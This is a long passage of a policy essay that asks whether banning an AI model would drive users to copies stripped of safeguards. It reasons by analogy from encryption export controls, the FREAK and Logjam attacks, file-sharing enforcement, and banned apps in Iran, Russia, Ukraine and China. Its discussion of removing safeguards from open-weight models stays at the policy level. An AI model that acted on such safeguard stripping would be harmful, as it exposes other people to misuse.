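Law enforcement and intelligence agencies considered strict export controls essential to fighting international crime and terrorism. Strong encryption would prevent investigators from reading messages, even with a warrant. American companies dominated the world software market, so the agencies reasoned that most foreigners would not have strong encryption if those companies could not export it.

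This reasoning depended on foreign products being worse. A paper from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposed the controls, quotes a Commerce Department report that called American encryption superior "on the whole". The report relied on a classified survey of 28 products released in 1994, and the government blacked out the analysis in the public version. Hoffman and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion five years later using a larger set of products. Neither side was neutral, but only Hoffman and colleagues published their reasoning. The foreign industry had also grown in the meantime.

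A more modest defence is that the controls could delay the adoption of default encryption in every browser, phone and email program, even if they couldn't stop terrorists from downloading PGP. Many criminals are careless and use whatever is on their computer, so the default matters more for them than the best product available. A committee of the US National Research Council seems to have seen some value in delay. In 1996 it called widespread use of cryptography "inevitable in the long run" and, on balance, beneficial, yet it advised the government to relax the controls gradually rather than abolish them.

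Some evidence suggests that the controls did cause delay. A 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, found that American software still dominated world markets, but that the controls may have discouraged American firms from improving the security of general-purpose software. The second finding is more credible because the agencies that ran and defended the policy were acknowledging harm to American business. Browsers provide further evidence of delay. Netscape and Microsoft already had 128-bit versions, so only the law kept these from their foreign customers, and the weak versions disappeared soon after the law changed.

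Encrypted email, by contrast, did not become normal after the government relaxed the rules in January 2000. In June 2001 Zimmermann still described PGP as practically the only way to encrypt email, and people had to install and learn it as a separate program. Something other than the export law was holding email encryption back, probably this inconvenience. The controls therefore seem to have delayed strong encryption for several years where it was already built into a product, as in browsers, and much less where users had to seek it out.

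Nobody outside the agencies knows what they learned during those years, so the crimes they prevented cannot be weighed against the losses of people whose weak encryption failed to protect them. According to eWeek, Zimmermann acknowledged that criminals and terrorists used PGP and said he wished they did not, but he also said it had saved lives around the world. He thought society had made the right choice. That judgement is hard to test because there is no reliable count of the lives saved or the crimes concealed.

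Schneier and colleagues addressed a similar argument in 2016, when several governments were considering requiring back doors in encryption products. They accepted that back doors would catch criminals too lazy or foolish to switch products, but thought the police would catch these people anyway through their other mistakes. They gave no figures to support this. If they are wrong, and many serious offenders do use whatever product is the default, delaying strong encryption in default products would help the police more than the availability of foreign products would suggest.

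### The bill that came in 2015

Browser makers dropped their export versions in 2000, but many web servers continued to support export-grade encryption so that old browsers could still connect. In 2015 researchers showed how attackers could use this support against people with modern software.

Before a browser and a website can use a 128-bit key, they have to agree on one, often by using RSA. Breaking an RSA key means finding the prime factors of a very large number. RSA keys have to be far longer than 128 bits to be safe, but the export rules had limited them to 512 bits. Researchers first factored a number of that size in 1999. By 2015 anyone could do it in hours on rented computers for about $100, according to Threatpost.

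To carry out the attack, known as FREAK, an attacker had to be on the network between the victim and the website. The attacker requested an export-grade key from the website, received a 512-bit one and passed it to the victim's browser. The browser had not requested weak encryption, but a programming error made it accept the key. An attacker who factored the key could then read and alter everything the browser and the website exchanged. Many websites used the same weak key for days, so an attacker had time to factor it before choosing a victim.

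On 3 March 2015, the day researchers announced the flaw, 36.7% of servers with certificates that browsers trusted still accepted export-grade RSA, according to daily scans by Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015). So did 26.3% of all servers offering secure web pages and 9.6% of those at the million most popular web addresses. Within about a week, the share had fallen to 6.5% among servers with trusted certificates, but only to 8.5% among those at the most popular addresses. The cryptographer Matthew Green's *Attack of the week* (2015) suggests why the share fell so fast among servers with trusted certificates. Most of the affected sites seemed to belong to content delivery networks, companies such as Akamai that serve web pages for many others, so a few companies could fix much of the problem. The websites of the White House and the NSA were also vulnerable, as was the FBI's page for tips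 from the public.

The Logjam attack, published later that year, used a flaw in the protocol itself. It targeted Diffie-Hellman, another method of agreeing on a key, in which both sides calculate with a shared prime number. In *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues found that 8.4% of the secure sites among the million most popular still supported the export-grade form, which used a 512-bit prime. Most of the work of breaking it depends only on the prime, and more than 92% of the vulnerable servers used one of the same two primes. After a week of computation on a prime, the researchers could break each connection that used it in about a minute. They could compromise connections to more than 7% of the most popular secure sites.

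The more common of the two primes came with Apache, a widely used program for running websites. Apache's developers introduced it in 2005, five years after the United States had relaxed the rules, to maintain compatibility with browsers that were already obsolete. Adrian and colleagues call this technical debt, meaning work that programmers put off and have to do later. The original designers meant for only the NSA to be able to break the short keys, but after two decades of faster computers and better mathematics, much less powerful attackers could break them too.

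These percentages measure how many servers were open to attack, not how many people were attacked. FREAK also required a vulnerable browser, and Firefox and Chrome on Windows were safe, so the total damage could have been small. Still, the people at risk in 2015 included Americans, whom the export rules had never barred from using strong encryption. In the 2016 talk *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography*, Adrian argued that the regulations had weakened protocol design so much that they directly harmed people using modern encryption.

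### How far the comparison with AI models goes

The most important difference between the two cases is that modifying an export browser made its user safer, whereas stripping an open-weight model removes protections that mainly benefit other people. A German bank customer who added WebSecure to an export browser was better protected against thieves than one who left it unmodified. The NSA would see the two changes as more alike, since both remove a limit that the state relied on to prevent harm. But nearly everyone who banks online gains from strong encryption, while most people who use an AI model have little to gain from removing its safeguards. Demand for the add-ons is therefore a poor guide to how many users of a banned AI model would switch to a stripped copy. In the earlier sum of harm, an increase in modified browsers mostly added users who posed no danger to anyone.

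Netscape and Microsoft obeyed the export controls because they had businesses to protect, and their customers complied without having to decide anything. PGP's users had already decided that they wanted strong encryption, and the law gave them little reason to change their minds. A ban on an AI model would probably divide people in a similar way, with the least effect on those who had gone out of their way to get the model.

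Foreign suppliers would also fill the gap left by a prohibited AI model, though perhaps more slowly than they did with encryption. The mathematics of encryption was public, and the Cato Institute paper pointed out that anyone abroad could download the code for most of the popular strong methods for free. A company as small as Brokat could build a competitive product within a few years. Training a leading AI model takes far more money and computing power, so fewer countries could produce a substitute if one became unavailable. But where an open-weight model is already on computers in many countries, a foreign website only has to host a copy.

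FREAK and Logjam are less relevant to an outright ban on an AI model. Both attacks were possible because the law had led programmers to build a weak encryption option into a widely used protocol, and banning a model adds no such option. A closer equivalent would be a law requiring AI developers to build in a way for the authorities to read users' conversations, because attackers might eventually find it too.

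Published code is as hard to withdraw now as it was in 1991, even for its developers. The anonymous developers of TrueCrypt, a free disk-encryption program, abandoned it in 2014. Schneier and colleagues found three successors under development in three countries, and 182 GitHub projects containing copies of its code. Volunteers can keep such a program up to date, just as they turned the first PGP into a much better one in fifteen months. They can also adapt an open-weight model, but they can rarely afford to train its successor. A prohibited model would stay available, as PGP did, but it would fall further behind the legal alternatives each year unless someone with a great deal of computing power released a new one.

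## File-sharing: lawsuits, site blocks and the users who stayed

File-sharing offers better evidence than encryption of how people respond to a prohibition, because researchers recorded what people did online before and after courts and governments acted against file-sharing.

### What replaced Napster

Napster, launched in June 1999, let people search for music on one another's computers and download it. The company kept the index of available songs on its own server, so shutting down that server would disable the service. The recording industry won a legal battle that shut Napster down in 2001. *Piracy, Music and Movies* (Adermon and Liang, 2010) lists Gnutella, Kazaa and Grokster among Napster's successors. These peer-to-peer networks let users exchange files without relying on a central server.

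BitTorrent, released in 2001, breaks a file into pieces, and everyone downloading the file also uploads the pieces they already have. People still needed a website to find files. The Pirate Bay, which started in Sweden in 2003, was the largest of these sites by 2008. Police seized its servers in 2006, and a court convicted four of its operators in April 2009, but the site kept running.

Because there was no central server to close, the American recording industry announced in 2003 that it would sue individual users. News reports soon claimed that the number of file-sharers had halved. Karagiannis, Broido and colleagues argued in *Is P2P dying or just hiding?* that such counts missed a lot of traffic. Early file-sharing programs each used a particular port, a number that tells a computer which program incoming data is for, so anyone watching the network could recognise them. Newer programs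 could use any port, including the usual one for web pages, and a growing number of networks encrypted their transfers.

The researchers recorded traffic on a major link between San Jose and Seattle and searched it, on every port, for patterns typical of file-sharing programs. By their most realistic estimate, file-sharing grew from 8% to 14% of southbound traffic between May 2003 and January 2004, and fell from 10.7% to 9.9% of northbound traffic. Each recording lasted only an hour, and the later one began in the afternoon instead of the morning. Small changes therefore mean little, but the recordings should have shown it if file-sharing had halved.

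Many of the users who became harder to monitor probably never decided to hide. Older programs let users change the port, but by 2004 new ones automatically picked a random port at installation. Developers did this partly because of the lawsuits and partly because some internet providers were slowing traffic on the familiar ports. Users of a banned AI model could likewise end up with a version without safeguards, even if they never sought one, if most of the copies still in circulation had their safeguards removed.

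### Blocking one site, then many

British courts ordered six internet providers, which together had 98% of the market, to block sites where people found pirated films and television. In May 2012 the providers blocked The Pirate Bay, which reportedly had 3.7 million British users. They blocked 19 more sites in November 2013 and another 53 in November 2014. The blocks did not remove any files from the internet. Users could still go to another site, find a copy of the blocked one at a new address, or get around the block with a VPN.

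For *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (2020), Danaher, Hersh and colleagues obtained data from a company that pays people to let its software record their browsing. For the 2014 wave of blocks, they had the monthly site visits of 24,620 people, from three months before the blocks to three months after. For the two earlier waves, the company released only averages for ten groups of users, sorted by how often they had visited the sites before the block.

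Nearly everyone in the country faced the same blocks, so there was no unaffected group for comparison. The researchers compared heavy users of the blocked sites with light users instead, since a person who had never visited those sites lost nothing. If the two groups' legal viewing had been changing at the same rate, and then grew faster among the heavy users after the block, the block was the likely cause. In simplified form, the model is:

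log(visits) = the user's normal level + the general trend + β × earlier visits to the blocked sites

The last term applies only after the block. For legal subscription sites in 2014, β was 0.0104. A person who had visited the blocked sites ten times a month therefore made about 11% more visits to these legal sites than they would have without the block. The table gives the estimated effects on people who had used the blocked sites. Torrent sites index files shared through BitTorrent, and cyberlockers store the files.

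| Block | Legal subscription sites | Other piracy sites | VPN sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pirate Bay, May 2012 | No lasting rise | Visits to other torrent sites rose | Rose |
| 19 sites, November 2013 | Up 8% | Visits to cyberlockers fell, with no sign of a fall at torrent sites | Rose |
| 53 sites, November 2014 | Up 7–12% | Fell | No clear change |

The 2012 block of The Pirate Bay mainly moved its users elsewhere. The site's heaviest users visited it 231 times a month before the block and 12 times a month afterwards, while their visits to other torrent sites rose from 80 to 103. That increase replaced only about a tenth of the lost visits, but one visit can include many downloads, and some people may have used copies of The Pirate Bay that the researchers did not track. A Dutch study that Danaher and colleagues summarise found no lasting fall in total piracy after internet providers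 in the Netherlands blocked the same site.

Danaher and colleagues attribute the different results to the effort of finding a replacement. Someone who loses only The Pirate Bay probably knows another site already, but someone who loses 19 or 53 sites may have to find an unfamiliar one, learn how it works and risk downloading malicious software. A Netflix subscription, which cost from £6.99 a month, may then seem less trouble.

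In 2013, only visits to cyberlockers fell. If the larger blocks had instead frightened people by signalling that the authorities were getting serious, visits to every kind of piracy site should have fallen. Several of the blocked sites had been collections of links to cyberlockers, so blocking them made those files harder to find but had no effect on torrents. This test is not conclusive, because the heavy users had already been turning to other torrent sites before the 2013 blocks.

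Many more people were also using legal streaming sites by late 2013 than at the time of the first block, which came four months after Netflix opened in Britain. Blocking a single site might therefore have had more effect in 2013 than in 2012. Evidence from elsewhere makes the researchers' explanation more plausible, though. When the German authorities closed Kino.to, a popular link site, new link sites appeared and legal viewing did not rise. By contrast, the closure of Megaupload, a cyberlocker that held a vast number of files, raised digital film revenues by 6.5% to 8.5%. The effect seems to depend on how much pirated material becomes hard to reach, and blocking many sites is one way to restrict the supply.

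Even the larger blocks turned few people into paying customers. The 2014 increase was about 0.2 visits to legal sites per person a month. Users of the blocked sites who had no subscription became 1.1 to 1.5 percentage points more likely to get one. The researchers could follow people for only three months after each block, so the effect may have faded later as users found new sites. The American film industry's trade association helps fund the research centre that carried out the study but does not control its work.

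In 2014, the 122 people who had used the blocked sites most cut their visits to all piracy sites from 264 a month to 78, while the 19,525 lightest users increased theirs from 3.7 to 4.6. Some of the heaviest users' drop would have happened anyway, because people selected for unusually heavy use in one period tend to use less later. Few people seem to have relied on VPNs to get round the blocks. Visits to the blocked sites fell by 88%, and the tracking software could record those visits even through a VPN because it ran on users' own computers. Visits to VPN sites rose mostly among the heaviest users, but reached only 0.7 a month even in the heaviest group of 2013.

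### Sweden's law of 2009

On 1 April 2009, Sweden implemented IPRED, a European directive that let copyright holders ask a court to make an internet provider identify the person behind an IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. Courts would do this only for people who had uploaded protected files or downloaded large amounts. But BitTorrent makes nearly every downloader an uploader too. This had made the networks hard to shut down, and it now exposed their users to these court orders.

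Swedish internet traffic fell by 40% on the law's first day. *Piracy and music sales* (Adermon and Liang, 2014) compared Sweden with Norway and Finland, which had no such reform, and estimated that the law reduced traffic by 16% and raised music sales by 36% over six months. Piracy must have fallen by more than 16%, since total traffic also includes other uses, such as email and web pages. The total includes encrypted file-sharing too, so people hiding their activity could not alone explain the drop.

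Both effects had almost disappeared after six months. In an earlier working paper, Adermon and Liang estimated that traffic was 22.5% lower in the first quarter and 14.3% lower in the second, with no clear effect in the third. They think the effects probably faded because enforcement was weak. Officials had expected 400 to 800 court cases a year, but there were only a few in the first two years, and all of them were delayed while the Supreme Court waited for a European ruling. Several internet providers also began to delete the records that linked IP addresses to customers. As people noticed that nobody was being punished, the threat of punishment deterred them less.

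Lund University researchers surveyed about 1,000 Swedes aged 15 to 25 shortly before the law and about 1,000 more in October 2009 (Larsson and Svensson, 2010, *Compliance or Obscurity?*). A third survey followed in early 2012 (Larsson, Svensson and de Kaminski, 2012, *Online Piracy, Anonymity and Social Change*). The share who never shared files illegally rose from 21.6% to 38.9% after the law, and the share who did so daily fell from 10.6% to 6.4%. Respondents felt no more social pressure to obey copyright law than before, so fear of punishment explains the decline better than a change in their views.

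The surveys also asked about anonymity services, mainly VPNs that hide a user's IP address. Among people who shared files more than once a week, their use rose from 13.2% to 23.0%. Larsson and Svensson took this as evidence that enforcement drives people to hide, but the number of frequent sharers fell sharply over the same period. The next table converts the published percentages into numbers of people.

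| How often respondents shared files | Anonymity users, early 2009 | October 2009 | Early 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 6 of 217 | 21 of 384 | 32 of 389 |
| Once a week or less | 38 of 464 | 36 of 413 | 62 of 414 |
| More than once a week | 43 of 325 | 43 of 187 | 57 of 206 |

Forty-three frequent file-sharers used an anonymity service before the law, and 43 did after it. They made up a larger proportion of frequent file-sharers after the law because the total fell by 138, with nearly all of the drop among people who didn't use such a service. This composition effect is easy to mistake for frequent file-sharers starting to use anonymity services.

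### Did the committed users stay, and did they hide?

If commitment means sharing often, the Swedish figures contradict the worry that the committed users would be the ones who stayed, though another definition could give a different answer. Frequent sharers made up 41% of all sharers before the law and 31% after it. Their number fell by 42%, while the number who shared once a week or less fell by only 11%, partly because some frequent sharers cut down instead of stopping.

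The worry is correct if commitment means taking precautions against being caught. Among frequent and occasional sharers combined, the number with an anonymity service hardly changed, from 81 to 79, while the number without one fell from 708 to 521. People who already used such a service had little reason to stop, because the law depended on identifying sharers and the service hid who they were. This matches the case in the earlier example of a banned AI model where ordinary users leave and everyone with a stripped copy stays.

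Conversion is harder to judge because each survey questioned different people. Some of the original 43 may have stopped sharing while others took up an anonymity service. With numbers this small, the surveys could also miss a rise or fall of around 40% by chance. The number of people who used an anonymity service but said they never shared files rose from 6 to 21. Some of them may have been sharing files but no longer admitting it. Even if all 15 additional people were, the number of sharers who hid would have risen only from 81 to 94.

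Business records suggest a much stronger reaction. One Swedish anonymity service told Larsson and Svensson that its subscriptions grew by 298% between 15 March and 1 May 2009, and that it could have sold more if its systems had not been overloaded. Swedish Google searches for another service, Relakks, rose to almost ten times their normal level. But the searches subsided within about a month, much as interest in VPNs jumped when Italy blocked ChatGPT in 2023. The new subscribers may also have been older than 25, or have cancelled before October. Some people surely started hiding because of the law, but if use among frequent sharers had doubled and stayed at that level, the October survey should have found far more than 43.

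People also overestimated how strongly they would react. Before the law, 61% of respondents said they would use an anonymity service if new legislation made them more likely to be held liable. Seven months after the law took effect, 10.2% of respondents were using one. Anyone who asks an AI model's users what they would do after a ban should expect a similar gap.

By early 2012, the figure had reached 14.9%. Larsson and colleagues note that most of this later growth was among people who shared little or nothing, and suggest that concern about government surveillance had become a reason to hide. Fear of copyright enforcement may also have contributed, since Sweden had appointed more specialist police and prosecutors and convicted a record number of file-sharers in 2011.

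A much larger survey, reported in *Law, Norms, Piracy and Online Anonymity* (Larsson, Svensson and colleagues, 2012), covered people who were still using The Pirate Bay two years after the Swedish court convicted its operators. The questionnaire was on the site for three days in April 2011 and received over 75,000 responses from around the world. Of those who answered the question about anonymity, 17.8% used a VPN or similar service, and another 51% said they would like to be anonymous but weren't. People who downloaded daily were hardly more likely to use such a service than people who downloaded once a month. But 31% of people who uploaded new material every day used one, compared with 14% of those who never uploaded any.

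These figures show that most people will keep using a forbidden service without taking even a simple precaution. They cannot show who had started to hide because of enforcement, since there was no earlier survey of the site's users. Daily uploaders were only about one in twenty respondents, but everyone else depends on what they supply. People who produce and redistribute stripped AI models have a similar role, and would probably also be the hardest to deter.

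Using a VPN is only partly comparable to removing a model's safeguards. A VPN protects file-sharers from legal punishment, so stricter enforcement gives people a direct reason to get one. Removing a model's safeguards doesn't hide its user from the police. A ban would therefore give people a good reason to download the model through a VPN, or to run it on their own machine instead of a rented one, but a much weaker reason to remove its safeguards.

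### Streaming as the lawful substitute

By the last quarter of 2009, Swedish internet traffic had returned to its expected level. Yet the Lund survey that October found that only 61% of young people shared files at all, down from 78%, and the figure was about the same in early 2012. Respondents may have become less honest once the law made sharing riskier, or the remaining sharers may have downloaded more. Adermon and Liang raise another possibility in their working paper, that people had moved to legal streaming services, which also generate traffic.

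Consumer surveys in that paper support the last explanation. In June 2009, 23% of Swedish file-sharers said they had stopped because of the law and 37% said they had cut back. About half of those who had stopped or cut back had turned to free, ad-funded streaming services. A year later, the researchers asked people who were sharing less than the year before for their reasons, and allowed more than one. The most common was Spotify, the Swedish music service, at 56%, compared with 34% for the law.

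The law and the streaming services probably helped each other. Fear gave people a reason to try Spotify, and many who liked it had no reason to go back to file-sharing when the fear wore off. TorrentFreak's *Anti-Piracy Law Boosted Music Sales, Plunged Internet Traffic* (2014) reports that the rise in digital music sales was the only effect to outlast the first six months. A short period of deterrence can have a lasting effect if users find an alternative they like as much in the meantime.

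For most users of a forbidden AI model, the equivalent of Spotify would be a permitted model that is about as capable and as cheap. A company that must keep its data on its own machines would need a permitted open-weight model. Security researchers whose work triggers refusals might instead need a hosted model with looser safeguards, available to people whose identity and employer the provider has checked. With such access, Hugging Face might not have turned to a Chinese model during the attack described earlier.

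Spotify offered pirates the same songs they had been taking illegally, but no lawful company will sell fraudsters help with fraud. Good substitutes for a banned AI model would therefore draw away mainly harmless users. They would still reduce the risk that these users turn to a copy of the banned model with its safeguards removed, because people who have moved to a permitted model that works well are unlikely to go looking for one.

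The British blocks suggest that if only one host removes stripped models, people will mostly move to other hosts, as has happened with banned image models. If several hosts acted together, finding a copy would take more effort, and more people might settle for a lawful model. But a block inconveniences film fans repeatedly because they keep looking for new films, whereas someone who has downloaded an AI model rarely needs to return to the site.

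## Banned apps and banned online communities

Swedish file-sharers who hid behind a VPN still downloaded the same songs and films as everyone else. But when a government blocks an app, people may move to a copy altered by someone else, as millions of ordinary users did in Iran. That is closer to what people fear would happen if AI models were banned.

### Iran's altered versions of Telegram

Telegram is a messaging app with public channels that many people use to follow the news. It had a reported 40 million monthly users in Iran when the authorities blocked it in April 2018. The Center for Human Rights in Iran's *Why Did Telegram Warn Users That Iranian Versions of the Telegram App* (2018) explains that officials had spent months unsuccessfully pressing the company to move its servers to Iran and obey local censorship rules. Protesters had also used the app the previous winter to spread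 word of gatherings.

Kargar and McManamen report in *Censorship and Collateral Damage* that Iranians rushed to VPNs and similar tools, which the government also tried to block. Unofficial versions of the app were an easier way to keep using Telegram, which publishes its app's source code and lets outside programmers connect their own versions to its servers. Two Iranian-made versions, Hotgram and Telegram Talaeii ("Telegram Gold"), gave people the same conversations and most of the same channels through servers inside Iran. In July 2018 the country's assistant prosecutor general put their combined users at 30 million.

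That figure comes from an official of the state that licensed the apps, and it may count people twice if they installed both. Some people probably kept the official app too. Even if the true number was half as large, 15 million people, more than a third of Telegram's former Iranian audience, were using an altered version three months after the block.

Smart Land Solutions claimed to have made the apps, but little is known about the company. In November 2018 a member of parliament said that a domestic security agency had developed them and that a copy of their data stayed in the country. The telecommunications minister had denied giving any help, but the secretary of Iran's Supreme Cyberspace Council contradicted him. State agencies could access the servers regardless of who wrote the software. Three Iranian security researchers reported that Telegram Talaeii could steal Telegram login codes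 and collect lists of the people its users talked to.

The apps also censored what people could read, hiding the channels of the BBC's Persian service and of a group that distributes VPNs. Global Voices' *In Iran, state-sanctioned messaging apps are the new hallmark of internet nationalization* (2018) adds that they hid Radio Farda, a news service funded by the US government. People who had installed an altered app to get around censorship therefore still faced some of it.

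In December 2018 Telegram began warning users of both apps that they were unsafe. Packet Storm's *Spying concerns raised over Iran's official COVID-19 detection app* reports that Google removed them from its app store over accusations that they secretly collected data. An Iranian app store had also carried them, so Google controlled only one of the ways to get them.

In March 2020 a security researcher working with the technology site Comparitech found 42 million records about Iranian Telegram users, including usernames and phone numbers, on a server without a password. At least one person had copied the records to a hacker forum before the hosting company took the database down. Telegram blamed unofficial versions of its app that had extracted users' contacts. The company had an interest in blaming someone else, but if it was right, the database also included people who had never installed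 an altered app and were exposed because a friend or colleague had.

The official app had not kept Iranians entirely safe either. In 2016 hackers identified the phone numbers of 15 million Iranian users and broke into more than a dozen accounts, probably with the help of phone companies that intercepted activation messages. The altered apps made it much easier to monitor people who were already at risk.

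This is strong evidence for conversion. Most of these users had been content with the official app, and probably few wanted one that monitored and censored them. They switched to it because it was easier to use than a VPN. The same could happen with a banned AI model if copies stripped of safeguards were the easiest to find.

The comparison has limits, because the Iranian government wanted people to use the altered apps. It licensed the apps, which gave it access to conversations it had failed to get from Telegram. A government that bans an AI model for safety reasons would not license a copy with its safeguards removed. The Iranian apps also mainly endangered their users and those users' contacts, whereas a model without safeguards mainly endangers other people.

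### Russia's smaller repetition

Russia restricted Telegram more gradually. According to Carnegie Politika (2026), the authorities blocked calls, tested complete shutdowns in some regions, and slowed the app nationwide in February 2026. Almost 96 million people in Russia used Telegram, and by March many of them could open it only with a VPN.

A Russian company offered a version of Telegram called Telega, which it advertised as working without a VPN. Telega's monthly audience grew by 160% in March, the fastest growth of any messaging app in the figures cited in Meduza's *Asian messaging apps surge 60% in Russia as Telegram faces restrictions* (2026).

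On 18 March Telega's makers switched on a hidden feature that sent users' traffic through the company's own servers. The anonymous researchers behind the website telega-research published the steps of their analysis so that others could check them. They found that the app contained an extra encryption key, which Telegram's servers rejected and Telega's accepted. This let the makers read, store and change messages, or act from a user's account, though the analysis does not establish whether they did. Telega had also disabled secret chats, which only the sender and recipient can read, and silently ignored requests to start one.

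Apple removed Telega from its app store on 9 April. Eight days later, iPhones stopped opening installed copies and showed a warning that the app contained malicious code, as Meduza's *Apple warns Russian iPhone users* (2026) reported. Android users could still get it from Google's store and a Russian one, according to www1.ru's *Telega Blocked* (2026). The makers closed the service on 1 July, saying it could not meet all legal requirements and citing its removal from Apple's store. CNews' *Приложение «Телега», позволявшее официально обходить блокировку Telegram, закрывается* (2026) described its audience as many millions.

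The Iranian pattern recurred on a smaller scale. Telegram's founder, Pavel Durov, said in April that 65 million Russians were using the official app every day through VPNs, according to Meduza's *Telegram founder says 65 million Russians use app daily via VPN* (2026). Durov has good reason to give a high number, but if it is even roughly right, far more Russians kept the official app than switched to Telega. Russia had already blocked several other messaging services, which may have taught people to use VPNs before they needed one for Telegram.

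Apple's action probably helped as well. It could disable an app on phones it had already sold, which has no counterpart for downloaded weights.

Criminals, like governments, exploit the demand for unofficial versions. The security firm Symantec found that MobonoGram 2019, an app built from Telegram's code, loaded malicious websites in the background. The app was available in countries that had banned Telegram and had more than 100,000 downloads before it left Google's store, according to *Unofficial Telegram App Secretly Loads Infinite Malicious Sites*. In July 2026 a Russian cybersecurity lecturer warned that criminals were using unofficial versions of Telegram to lock people's iPhones and demand money (Lenta.ru, *Россиян предупредили о новых блокировках телефонов из-за Telegram*, 2026). A ban on an AI model could give criminals a similar opportunity, since people looking for a missing download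 will install software from strangers.

### Who stopped posting on VKontakte

In May 2017 Ukraine ordered internet providers to block VKontakte (VK), Russia's equivalent of Facebook, to limit Russian propaganda and surveillance. Users could still legally reach VK through a VPN. If a ban drives out only users who sympathise with it, pro-Ukrainian users should have left VK and pro-Russian users should have kept using it.

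The political scientist Yevgeniy Golovchenko tested this in *Fighting Propaganda with Censorship*. He compared users in Crimea, which Russia controlled and where the ban did not apply, with users living up to 50 kilometres north of it, where the ban did apply. He measured activity by counting posts on users' own pages. Activity in both areas had followed a similar trend before the ban, so he could use Crimea to estimate what would have happened further north without one.

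At least 90% of the users on the Ukrainian side were still logging on a month or more after the ban, most likely through VPNs, but they posted much less. Golovchenko reports on The Journal of Politics blog (2021) that posting fell as much among pro-Russian users as among pro-Ukrainian ones. People with close ties to users in Russia also cut back at least as much as people with few such ties. He concludes that the inconvenience mattered more than politics. A VPN added only a few seconds to logging in, but that was enough to discourage people who knew how to get round the block.

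Posts are an imperfect measure, because someone who reads propaganda every day but never posts counts as inactive. Still, this is good evidence against the claim that a ban deters only people who agree with it.

*The Effects of Banning the Social Network VK in Ukraine*, a study by Dek, Kononova and Marchenko for NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, examined more than 300,000 profiles over about two years. Euromaidan Press summarises the results in *Two important results of Ukraine’s ban of VKontakte Russian social network* (2019). About two thirds of personal accounts stopped posting after the ban. Of the 467 accounts that had posted about ideology before it, only 39 did so afterwards. Pro-Russian material came to dominate, and several kinds of pro-Ukrainian posts vanished.

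Much of this is a composition effect. The researchers took two random samples of about 300,000 posts each, one from before the ban and one from after, and found 22% more ideological posts in the second. But total posting had fallen from 101,000 posts a day to about 38,000. If the samples were representative, the number of ideological posts fell by roughly half even though their share rose.

The ideological users who stayed also became less active, going from four posts a day to 1.6. The typical user went from one post every four days to one every ten. Both are falls of 60%, which closely matches Golovchenko's finding. Ideological users were less likely to leave altogether, perhaps because they had been posting sixteen times as often as the typical user and were more used to the site.

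Ideological users had 197 friends on average before the ban and 501 after it. If these averages describe the same accounts, the departure of 39 out of 467 could not have caused such a rise, so the remaining users must have added many new friends. Dek and colleagues also found that ideological groups' activity, measured by reposts, had not fallen. Most of their opponents had left, so committed users were writing to people who already agreed with them.

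Later bans on Russian media had mixed effects on committed users. The European Union banned the state outlets RT and Sputnik in 2022. *Censorship in Democracy* (Caesmann, Grigoletto and Gschwent, 2026) compared Twitter users connected to the two outlets with unconnected users, inside and outside the EU. The connected EU users reduced their pro-Russian output by 21.7%, and other suppliers did not fill the gap. YouTube banned Russian state channels worldwide the same year. *Information control on YouTube during Russia’s invasion of Ukraine* (Golovchenko, Pedersen and Raaschou-Pedersen, 2025), which used 12 million comments, found however that people sought out similar material on less visible pro-Kremlin channels. This was easy because those channels were on the same site.

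### How the Instagram block spread VPNs in China

On 29 September 2014, during mass protests in Hong Kong, the Chinese government suddenly blocked Instagram. Estimates of VPN use in mainland China at the time ranged from 3% to 15% of internet users.

Hobbs and Roberts (2018), in *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information*, collected public Instagram posts tagged with a location in mainland China. After China blocked Instagram, anyone posting from there had to use a VPN or a similar tool. The number of people in the sample who posted each day fell from 6,368 to 3,376, so about 53% carried on. The app VPN Express rose overnight from 1,229th to sixth among iPhone downloads in China. The researchers estimate very roughly that between 8 and 16 million people bypassed the block to keep using Instagram.

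Users who stayed on the app after the block had received more likes and comments beforehand than those who left, which suggests that habit kept them there. They did not appear to be political. When new users began to join Twitter, which China had blocked since 2009, almost 80% of the accounts they first followed were about entertainment or sport.

But people who get a VPN to reach one blocked site can use it to reach the others too. On the day of the block, Twitter sign-ups from China rose by more than 600%. Visits to blocked Chinese-language Wikipedia pages also surged, including pages on the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown. Hobbs and Roberts call this a gateway effect, in which people learn to evade censorship to keep something familiar and then come across forbidden material they had never looked for.

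If a ban takes down an AI model's download page, someone who wants only the ordinary model may end up on a file-sharing site or forum that also offers copies with the safeguards removed. They would have had no reason to visit it before the ban. This may be the most plausible way for a ban to lead ordinary users to modified models.

The Chinese figures also suggest that most people who evade a block do not immediately move on to other blocked sites. Hobbs and Roberts estimate that about 160,000 people in mainland China tweeted on a typical day before the Instagram block, and that the number rose by 30%, or about 48,000, when it began. Perhaps half a million a day were still posting on Instagram. That is roughly one extra person tweeting for every ten who kept posting on Instagram, although many others may have read blocked pages without posting.

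Hobbs and Roberts expect gateway effects mainly when a block is sudden, people have no good substitute, and evasion is unlikely to be punished. They note that China had instead slowed Google for years before blocking it completely in 2014, which may have weaned users off it. Russia's experience with Telegram suggests that a gradual approach does not always work. The government tightened its restrictions over several months, yet if Durov's figure is roughly correct, tens of millions of people either learned to use VPNs or already knew how.

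### Two communities that left Reddit

None of these cases shows directly whether individual users became more extreme. A study of two communities that moved to their own websites comes closer. Both began on Reddit, a discussion site made up of thousands of communities. r/The_Donald supported Donald Trump and had a reputation for racism and harassment. r/Incels, which had been linked to mass murderers, brought together men who believed that their looks condemned them to rejection by women.

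Reddit banned r/Incels in November 2017 and stopped most members of r/The_Donald from posting there in February 2020. Leaders of both groups set up replacement websites and encouraged members to follow. In *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2020) used more than six million posts to compare the 120 days before each move with the 120 days after it. For each group, they fitted one straight line to the daily figures on Reddit and another to those on the new site, then measured the jump between the two lines. They left out the 15 days on either side of each move, when activity was erratic.

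The researchers could also follow 8,651 individual users from r/The_Donald and 286 from r/Incels who used the same name on both sites. The first three rows of the table compare the jump with the level that the earlier trend predicted for the day of the move.

| Change after the move | r/The_Donald | r/Incels |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomers per day | Down 36% | Down 96% |
| People posting per day | Down 63% | Down 81% |
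| Posts per day | Down 54% | Down 55% |
| Posts per active user | Up 31% | Up 123% |
| Posts by members with the same name on both sites (typical change) | Down 43% | Down 31% |

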